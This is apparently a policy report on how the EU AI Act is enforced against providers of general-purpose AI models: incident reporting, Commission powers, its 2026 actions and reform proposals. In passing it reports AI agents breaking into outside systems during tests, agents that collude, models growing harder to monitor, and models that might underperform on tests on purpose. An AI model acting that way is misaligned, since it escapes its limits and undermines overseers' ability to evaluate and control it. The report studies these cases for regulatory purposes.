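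A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal incident report, adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required a report, and Soares attributes this view to the Commission. However, the remarks Euractiv attributes directly to the spokesperson are narrower, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be to require a report. The Commission may therefore not have publicly taken the position that OpenAI broke the law.

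Whether OpenAI had to report depends largely on whose account is right. If the agents tried to steal credentials, they carried out a cyberattack, and a signatory would have a strong reason to report it within five days of finding out. If they only used the registry to get onto the internet, the case for reporting is much weaker, because four days without new accounts is a nuisance to programmers but is not irreversible and doesn't obviously disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also help to know whether the agents ran on a released model, and OpenAI is best placed to answer both questions.

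RubyGems also shows a weakness in the deadlines. The clock starts when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets more time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that the Code's signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. These measures should help with public events, such as a well-known registry closing to new users, but they help less when a small company never realises that its intruder was an AI agent.

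### What a foiled attack would require

Suppose the police arrest a man who has spent a month using a released model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. They find the plans on his laptop, but he has not yet accessed the waterworks' computers. Like the foiled biological plot discussed earlier, this is a near miss under the Code.

The company whose model he used does not have to send the AI Office an incident report. Besides considering whether to update its model report, it may have to review its whole safety framework. Samwald and colleagues require this review if a near miss is likely to indicate that the risks from at least one of the company's models are unacceptable.

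Near misses that involve "similar models" also trigger this duty, so every signatory with a comparable model might have to review its framework after the arrest. But the Code doesn't require the company directly concerned to tell the others what happened. They might know only what the police and the press have made public, which may leave out what the man asked the model and how it answered.

The AI Office can still learn of a near miss through a later report. Under the Code, a company reporting a serious incident should include any connected pattern it has noticed, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office could therefore learn of a failed plot only after a later one succeeded. GovAI recommends making it compulsory to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

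The reporting duty would be different if the facts changed slightly. If the man had already broken into the waterworks' network when the police caught him, the attack on the water supply would still have failed, but the intrusion itself could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days. The same deadline would apply if he had stolen the model's weights and never used them, provided that the model was on the market or the Commission is right that duties begin with training.

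## What the Commission can do to a provider, and what it has done

The Act gives the European Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority can ask the Commission to step in over a problem with a model if the authority needs that help for its own tasks. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls enforcement of the Act as a whole "hybrid" because the member states share it.

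The Commission's powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* contain the current wording. The stronger powers do not always require more proof than the weaker ones, which could matter a lot in an emergency.

### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

The AI Office has been talking to providers since their duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough.

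The Office also relies on other people to report problems. "Downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The complaint has to set out the facts and the provisions concerned, according to *Article 89, EU AI Act*, and it cannot be anonymous, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Employees and others with a professional connection to a company can report it anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which has a secure inbox for follow-up questions.

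Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it covers AI systems, not models as such. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A hospital could therefore use it to complain about a chatbot that helped its attackers. If the attackers had connected their own software to the model, the hospital would have no obvious way to complain. This probably matters little for a large attack, since the AI Office can act on a news report.

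The Office's scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert". The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) normally requires a simple majority of the whole panel. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its other powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to.

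### Demanding information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

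Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", as long as it does not mislead the Commission. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from others. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a provider risks a fine just for ignoring a request.

### Testing the model itself

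Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the Board, evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can check compliance this way only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, but it can investigate systemic risks without sending questions first. The Office probably does not have to wait for an alert from the scientific panel before a systemic-risk evaluation, because the Act says "in particular following" an alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents such an alert as the trigger.

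The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the company could watch the tests and quietly adjust the model to pass them.

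The Commission may bring in outside experts, and can appoint members of the scientific panel without a public call. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule someone out, which is useful because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

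Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is true only if the Commission is right that the Act covers unreleased models.

### Requiring changes, or taking the model off the market

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representatives. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, it can ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict access to the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

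The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request, but it cannot itself switch off a model. If a company would rather risk a fine than comply, its service keeps running in the meantime.

The wording is odd in two ways. First, the power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the four extra duties. To make a provider improve weak safeguards against misuse, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model first, use its power to restrict or withdraw the model, or threaten a fine for the breach. Second, the harshest measures have the vaguest test. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for better filters, but not before it can ask for the model to be withdrawn. A provider would probably argue in court that legislators cannot have meant this, and that a withdrawal needs at least as much evidence as a filter. The Commission could answer that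 the two provisions are separate and only one mentions an evaluation. The wording favours the Commission, though a court would still want to know why a milder measure would not have been enough.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This would often suit both sides, because the Commission gets safeguards and both avoid a dispute.

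Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The recital in Springlex (2024) describes these rights as a safeguard in addition to the Act's own. Under them, the authority must give its exact grounds and let the company respond before it acts, normally with at least ten working days to do so. In urgent cases involving health, safety or other public interests, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

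### Whether there is an emergency power

The Act has no article on interim measures against model providers, but the implementing regulation does. It lets the Commission order such measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the order can keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding" that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

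This power may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission wrote the regulation under two provisions of the Act that allow it to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Such a measure can fill in details but cannot add an important new power that legislators left out. A similar power over online platforms is in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already allows it to have a model taken off the market, and that the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly.

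The drafting causes other problems. On a literal reading, the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings, so it could lose the option by opening them too early. The regulation sets no limit on how long the measures last. The Act's list of grounds for a fine includes ignoring a request under Article 93 but not disobeying an interim order. A careful Commission lawyer would therefore probably base an urgent order on Article 93 as well.

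### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × turnover) and €15 million

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is 3%, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A small developer therefore risks a much larger fine relative to its size than a very large one does. The 3% limit is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the current sales of a fast-growing company.

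Even after a harmful outcome, the Commission can fine a provider only if it intentionally or negligently broke a relevant rule of the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or denied access for an evaluation. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies, but it does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

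The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

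### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, three weeks after it got them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She later told a Dublin conference that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's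 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The last topic is the most relevant to misuse.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

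By early October the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into outside systems, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Commission found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information. Uuk writes that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

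Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced any model evaluation, Article 93 measure or fine.

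Formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission would have to close them if it found no grounds for a fine. The companies would have at least two defences. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. OpenAI could also argue that the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before the Commission had any power to fine it. The duties already applied then, but EU law is strict about retroactive penalties, and a court might have to decide whether this fine would be one.

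Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell think the Commission should go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask it to follow up its questions with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, for instance about their use of computing power. This second request seems more important, because the Commission has so far relied on companies' own answers, and evaluation is the only power it has that lets it check for itself.

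After getting its powers, the Commission took about two months to question OpenAI about an incident that the company had publicly admitted in July. This is partly excusable, because the break-ins were over before the Commission could use its powers and the delay left no one under attack. The Commission has not yet had to show that it can move fast, so this case is a poor guide to how it would act in a real emergency.

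### If a model helped to disable hospitals

Suppose a criminal gang pays for an online service that runs a systemic-risk model. The gang gets around the safeguards, uses the model to find flaws in hospital software, and exploits them to shut down the computer systems of 40 hospitals in Germany and Poland. The model's weights are not public, and its provider is an American company that has signed the Code.

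| Time since the attack | What the Commission could do | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Demand logs, test results and safety documents | That it needs them to assess compliance |
| First day | Order interim measures, including a block on the model | Urgency, and an infringement at first sight |
| First week | Start an evaluation, with access to the model and its weights | That it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
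| First month | Ask for stronger safeguards | That the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| First day onwards | Ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model | That this is necessary and appropriate |
| Probably months later | Impose a fine | An infringement, and intent or negligence |

On the first day, the hardest thing to establish may be that a model was involved. Hospital technicians would see the damage but not the gang's conversations with a chatbot. The best evidence would be the provider's logs. The Commission can demand these with a very short deadline because the Act sets no minimum, though the implementing regulation requires it to take the company's interests into account. Even an urgent deadline would run only from the next working day, Tuesday.

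The Commission should already have the provider's safety framework and model report, and its staff could try the service that afternoon as ordinary customers. The provider could do far more that day by closing the gang's accounts and blocking similar requests. Most companies would surely do so without waiting for the Commission.

If the provider refused, the Commission would have to choose between its two ways of acting quickly. The urgency would be obvious, but an interim order also requires an apparent infringement, and a successful attack shows only that the safeguards failed. The case for an order would be strong if the model report showed that the company had skipped a required test, or if its staff had known for weeks about the trick the gang used, but weak if the company had tested thoroughly and the gang had found a new way in. Article 93 does not require an infringement, so it looks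 like the Commission's safer choice when a careful company has a dangerous model. The Commission could ask the company to suspend the model's hacking abilities for unverified customers, and hear its objections afterwards.

A full withdrawal would be harder to defend. The provider would point out that the gang could switch to a rival's model, and that other hospitals might depend on products built on this one. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but a gang outside the EU could still use it to attack European hospitals. Stronger safeguards would help more if the provider applied them everywhere, and the Commission could reasonably argue that a risk to European hospitals calls for those safeguards wherever the customer is.

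During the first week, the AI Office could consult the Board, appoint members of the scientific panel as experts and demand access to the model with its safeguards removed. The experts might build a copy of a hospital network, test how far the model gets with and without its safeguards, and compare the results with those of other models. A week would give them a rough answer at best. The 20 working days that the Code suggests for most evaluations would take nearly the whole month.

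By the end of the month, the Commission might have enough evidence to ask for specific safeguards, such as identity checks for customers who want help finding software flaws. The provider would probably offer something similar itself, and the Commission could make the offer binding. A fine would take longer, because the provider would have at least three weeks to answer the preliminary findings. Before imposing one, the Commission would also need to show that the provider had been negligent, which is much harder than showing that its model had been useful to the gang.

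If the gang had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the Commission could still question the provider, test the model and eventually impose a fine, but it could not get the gang's copy back.

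## Proposals for approval before release and other new duties

The Commission can question a provider, test its model and ask for its withdrawal, but the company decides whether to release the model. Several proposals would change that, or at least give public authorities more to check. As of early December 2026, none seems to have become a formal EU bill. The European proposals come mostly from think tanks and campaigners, while the most detailed drafts are American. Many were prompted by the summer's loss-of-control incidents, so they may not address misuse.

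### Pre-market authorisation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. In a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network without help. Two weeks later, Farrell (2026) warned in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that other companies might be less careful. OpenAI had just announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far looser restrictions.

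Farrell, who works for the think tank Pour Demain, wants a future revision of the Act to introduce pre-market authorisation for systemic-risk models. A provider would then need a public authority's permission before putting one on the EU market. Farrell offers no legal wording, but points out that EU law does not usually leave such decisions to companies when the product is a medicine, an aircraft, a chemical or a medical device. For the analogy to work, five things have to be true:

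1. A dangerous model can gravely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The company that profits from a release should not be the one to decide on it.
3. An authority can tell before release whether a model is safe enough.
4. It can find out quickly enough for the answer to matter.
5. Refusing approval keeps the model away from people who would misuse it.

Farrell argues for the first two and mostly takes the rest for granted.

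A bad medicine mostly hurts the people who take it, but a bioterrorist could use an AI model to harm people who have never used a chatbot.

EU law is less consistent than Farrell suggests about who decides whether a product can be sold. New medicines and airliners need a public authority's approval. But most chemicals need only registration, and the bodies that certify medical devices are often private companies that the manufacturer pays. One of them certified the quality system of the French firm PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Farrell also cites the AI Act's own conformity assessment as a precedent, but most providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, carry out that assessment themselves.

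### Is there an accepted test of safety?

Aviation has the clearest numerical safety limit. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from a French AI safety organisation, describes the EU's standard for large aircraft. Any failure that could destroy the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight, or less than once in about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. Engineers can design to this limit because they know roughly how often parts fail and can calculate how the failures combine. Nobody has comparable data on how often terrorists will turn to a chatbot, or how often they will succeed. The limit also covers only failures of the aircraft, not hijackings. Airports try to prevent those by screening passengers, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be checking customers.

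Medicines are probably a better comparison. Regulators use trials to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, without setting a fixed limit on harm. A human uplift study works a little like a trial. Suppose 9 of 50 novices complete a difficult laboratory step with a model's help, and 3 of 50 manage it with only a search engine. The model seems to triple their success rate, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. A bigger study could settle that, but the authority would still have to decide how much help is too much. A drug's benefits and harms fall on much the same patients, whereas the authority would have to weigh a model's modest benefits to millions of users against a tiny chance of a mass killing, and I don't know of any agreed way to do that.

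Tests can also miss things. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A capable model might also underperform on tests on purpose. The article therefore proposes that developers give safety guarantees before they build the riskiest models. This would help with theft because there would be no model yet to steal or test, but the guarantee would depend on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

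### Who would run it, and how long it would take

The AI Office is the obvious candidate to review models before release, though its evaluation unit had only 36 people in July. If each review took six people 20 working days, the period the Code suggests, the unit could handle about six a month. The Code's drafters expected at most about 15 companies in the class. If each had four models a year to review, the unit would have five reviews a month and six people left for all other work, including investigating incidents. It could barely manage this, and only if review teams stayed that small and reviews that short.

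Farrell proposes copying Britain, which pays its technical experts double the normal civil-service salary. The AI Office's specialists get contracts that come up for renewal every year and end after six years. Farrell also complained that the post of Lead Scientific Adviser was vacant. *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act* reports that the Commission has since appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

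The British institute published its tests of Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement. That is fast, but the tests covered only hacking, and the institute may have had the model for longer. The EU's assessment of a new medicine can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. If reviews of AI models took that long, companies would replace many models before their reviews finished. A month seems realistic for a narrow question, such as whether a model with its safeguards on gives novices more than a specified amount of help, but it is much too short to establish that a model is safe in general.

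### What authorisation would have stopped

It is hard to name a known case of misuse that this rule would have prevented. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos. Some of the tools used to make sexual deepfakes are far less capable than frontier models and would not have needed approval. The attackers of autumn 2026 exploited ordinary weaknesses, using cheap open models and closed models to which access had been illegally resold. An authority looking for catastrophic risks might well have approved those models. The rule is meant for a worse case than any so far, which is a legitimate reason to have it but makes its benefit very hard to estimate.

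Some of the harm from a delay would fall on the people the rule is meant to protect. If Europe gets a model a month after everyone else, attackers abroad can use it against European companies whose security staff are still waiting for it. An authority could reduce this problem by approving a model for vetted defenders first.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when a company wants to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them once they have been downloaded, whereas it can still add safeguards to a closed model after release. A month's delay also does less harm if a comparable closed model is already available. However, a developer outside the EU that ignores the Act today might ignore this rule too.

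### The American version

In 2026 the United States came close to an approval regime without passing a law. A June executive order called for a framework under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

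The government was worried about misuse. It cited a claimed jailbreak, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS writes that the models went offline worldwide, but the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes restrictions on users outside the United States.

Either way, the US government acted within three days of the release of Fable 5, and an EU authority that had to hear from the company first would struggle to act as quickly. The US government also kept much of its approach secret. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how the review worked, which models it covered and whether companies could really refuse. The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner asks whether it stops companies from sharing models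 with other governments. If it does, the AI Office might be unable to test an American model before its American release, even if EU law required it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a "full-on licensing regime". The bill relies on independent organisations to verify safety, which would ease the staffing problem but could repeat the mistake of the PIP case if the testers depend on the companies they test.

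The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This is better suited to loss of control, since the summer's break-ins happened during companies' own tests. It would do less about misuse by outside customers, though it might reveal how much damage a thief could do with an unreleased model. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

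Concern about loss of control also seems to be behind much of the political pressure. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) pointed to researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and its allies cited the summer's incidents in a September letter asking the Senate for government safety standards and compulsory independent testing. A licence could still cover misuse, but only if its standards include it.

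### Checking what companies report

In the November open letter to the EU's heads of state and government, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain make a less drastic proposal. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to verify what providers declare about their compute and test results.

Compute is probably the easier of the two to check. A company might report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold for the systemic-risk class, while its data-centre records show 10,000 H100 chips running for 40 days. At half their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the reported figure. The company could still be telling the truth if the chips averaged only 26% of peak speed, or spent some of the time on other projects. To find out, the AI Office would need the training logs and preferably outside records to compare them with, such as a cloud provider's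 bills.

The Office would check test results by rerunning a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. It would also have to look for tests that the company ran but left out of its report, which would require access to the company's internal records.

The Commission can already demand a provider's records and evaluate its model, so verification mostly requires staff and money. Forcing cloud companies to answer questions would require a change in the law, because the Commission's power to request information covers only the model's provider. Verification would help indirectly against misuse. It could expose a company that had understated how much its model helps with biological weapons, but it would not have stopped the autumn's cyberattacks. The signatories cite both Mythos's hacking abilities and the loss-of-control incidents, and verification is useful for both.

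They also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

### Limits on capabilities and checks on customers

Some campaigners want stricter limits on development. WeMove Europe's petition *L'IA doit être à notre service* (2026) asks the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe by design before they develop or sell them. It also asks the EU to lead efforts to pause dangerous development until independent evaluators are satisfied. The campaign began after a Meta model broke into a real company during testing, so it is mainly about loss of control. "Safe by design" is a demanding standard, and the petition doesn't specify what would count as proof.

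The SAFE AI Act is more specific. Hashim and colleagues write that under the act, the American government's AI testing centre could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses to develop new models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves too fast for humans to oversee. A limit designed to prevent misuse might instead prohibit a company from offering the public any model that gives novices more than a certain amount of help with a pathogen, however slowly the company had developed it. Such a limit would have the same measurement problems as approval before release.

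Customer checks are easier to specify. A provider could verify who is asking for advanced hacking or virology help, and look for accounts that seem to be reselling access. The Code of Practice already lists vetted access as an option, and a new duty in Article 55 could make it compulsory for the most dangerous capabilities. No detailed EU proposal of this kind seems to have appeared. That is a pity, because customer checks are one of the few ideas here that would have directly hindered the autumn attackers who relied on resellers. Criminals would use false identities, and honest researchers would lose some privacy, but a reseller with thousands of customers is fairly easy to spot.

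Someone would also have to decide who gets access. Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos started with companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and CEPS complains that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking to join. A legal duty could include criteria that let a hospital or a small water company qualify too.

### Open weights and the platforms that host them

CEPS considers the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, "the one lever Europe hasn't yet pulled". Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose app Italy banned within 72 hours, though people could still download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face. CEPS wants to give such platforms obligations of their own, but it doesn't specify them.

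A platform might have to ask anyone uploading a large new model whether the developer has notified the Commission, and hold back the files until it gets an answer. If the Commission later objected to the model, the platform would remove it and search for copies. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so the platform would also need to recognise near-copies among a very large number of harmless modified models. Determined attackers could still use file-sharing networks or a site outside the EU.

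So the rule would mainly stop casual users and slow down everyone else, which would help if defenders used the time. CEPS estimates that open models match the leading closed ones after about six months, and that a dangerous capability could then circulate without safeguards. A platform that delayed a release by two weeks would give defenders a little longer to fix the flaws that the new model is good at finding.

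### Suspension in an emergency

In July two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral voluntarily made a similar promise in November when they signed President Macron's Paris Call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA objects that the Call lacks enforcement power.

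Suspending a closed model is not very hard technically, because the company runs the computers. The EU's problem is mostly legal, since a court might not uphold the Commission's power to order urgent measures. Legislators could fix this by writing the power into the Act, with a time limit and a fine for disobeying. They could also let the Commission suspend a single ability, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, so that a hospital could keep using the same model to summarise patient notes.

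### Preparedness instead of new duties

CFG's *AI Preparedness* presents twenty policy options that should work in five scenarios for AI, from a plateau in progress to AI that automates its own development. Most would build up Europe's own capacity rather than add duties for model providers. Nine need only funding, seven need only legislation, and four need both.

Two of the six most urgent options deal directly with misuse. The first would fund research on making models, especially open ones, resistant to jailbreaks and other misuse, which CFG hopes would also reduce pressure for restrictive rules. The second would use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It is the only proposal here that would help regardless of which model an attacker used, but it does nothing about biological weapons. CFG also suggests that Europe develop ways to verify AI agreements between countries,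 for example by tracking chips and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The twenty options do not include pre-market authorisation, but this is weak evidence against it. CFG selected for measures that are politically feasible and useful in many scenarios. Those criteria tend to count against a rule that matters most in a disaster and that few governments would adopt before one.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) has similar priorities. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior experts, including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. Its front page lists cyber and biological attacks and loss of control as threats, but a central theme is guaranteed access to the best AI, mostly from abroad. It also proposes that Europe have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Requiring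 approval before release could conflict with the goal of guaranteed access if American companies responded by releasing their models late in Europe or not at all.

The Elcano Royal Institute proposes using the Act's periodic reviews to add high-risk uses. Using them to move the Code's four specified risks into the Act could do more to address catastrophic misuse. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, would then have an explicit legal duty to assess whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

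| Proposal | Mainly answers | Change to EU law | Effect on the autumn 2026 cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Both | A new article in the Act | Probably none |
| Verifying compute and test results | Both | Little, unless it covers cloud companies | None |
| Limits on the pace of development | Loss of control | A new article in the Act | None |
| Customer checks | Misuse | A new duty in Article 55 | Harder to resell access to closed models |
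| Duties for hosting platforms | Misuse | New rules for platforms | Slower spread of open models |
| Emergency suspension | Both | A clear power in the Act | Some, for closed models only |
| Research on resisting jailbreaks | Misuse | None | None yet, since it helps only future models |

### Whether the present law is enough

CEPS thinks the legal text "mostly already covers" the danger, and the Commission says it has "everything in place". They have a good case, since Lawfare ranks the Commission's existing powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI, and the Commission has not yet announced any evaluations under them.

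A new law would not solve that problem. An authority without enough good testers would approve or block models without understanding them. Approval could also backfire, because after an attack a company could point out that the state had examined its model and allowed it. Today the company alone has to defend its decision to release. And drafting and negotiating the new rules would occupy some of the officials who should be enforcing the existing ones.

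Enforcement can make a company follow its own safety framework, but it is much less clear that it can make the company adopt a stricter one. The Commission could argue that a lax framework fails to "mitigate" risk as Article 55 requires, though it has never tested this argument in a formal decision. Enforcement also does little about model weights that are already circulating, which is why CEPS wants new obligations for platforms despite its view of the legal text.

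One full evaluation of a leading model would be a good test of the Commission's existing powers. They probably work if the Commission gets access quickly, finishes within a month or two and persuades the company to fix what it finds. If the company spends a year disputing access in court, those powers need strengthening. Having the AI Office, the British institute and the developer test the same model without seeing one another's results would also be useful. If they disagreed about whether it crossed a dangerous threshold, approval would depend largely on who did the testing, and it would be too early to require approval before release.

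After a catastrophe, investigators should start with the provider's model report. If the company skipped tests or ignored warnings, enforcement failed. If it followed the Code fully and knowingly accepted a risk that most Europeans would have refused, the rules were too weak, and the argument for public limits or approval before release would be strong. If the attackers used downloaded weights, investigators should ask whether anyone could have stopped their publication.

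Legislators could draft an approval standard now and apply it to the models released in 2026, using the evidence available before each release. If the standard would have blocked half of the models, and none of the blocked models later contributed to serious misuse, it is probably too strict. If it would have approved all of them, it is unclear what the new procedure would add.

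## Proposals to make developers liable for harm

People hurt by an attack have to sue for compensation, because a fine does not compensate them. Civil liability law determines who must pay. Several members of the European Parliament want to make that law stricter for AI developers, partly to help victims and partly because a company that expects to pay for harm has more reason to prevent it.

### How liability differs from a fine

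The Commission can fine a provider for a careless or deliberate breach even if nobody has been harmed, whereas a liability claim requires harm. The victim brings the claim in a national court and receives any compensation.

The type of liability determines what the victim must prove. Under fault-based liability, the usual rule in national law, the victim must prove the damage, a careless or deliberate act by the defendant, and a causal link between the two. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Product liability is a form of strict liability in which the victim must also prove that the product was defective. If a car's brakes fail, for example, the injured driver must show that the brakes were less safe than people have a right to expect and that this caused the crash, but not that the factory was careless.

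Strict liability is attractive for the most capable models because it doesn't require an agreed safety test, as approval before release would. The company estimates the danger itself and pays damages if it was wrong. Fault-based liability, by contrast, can discourage companies from testing their models, because the results could later prove that they knew about a risk and went ahead.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

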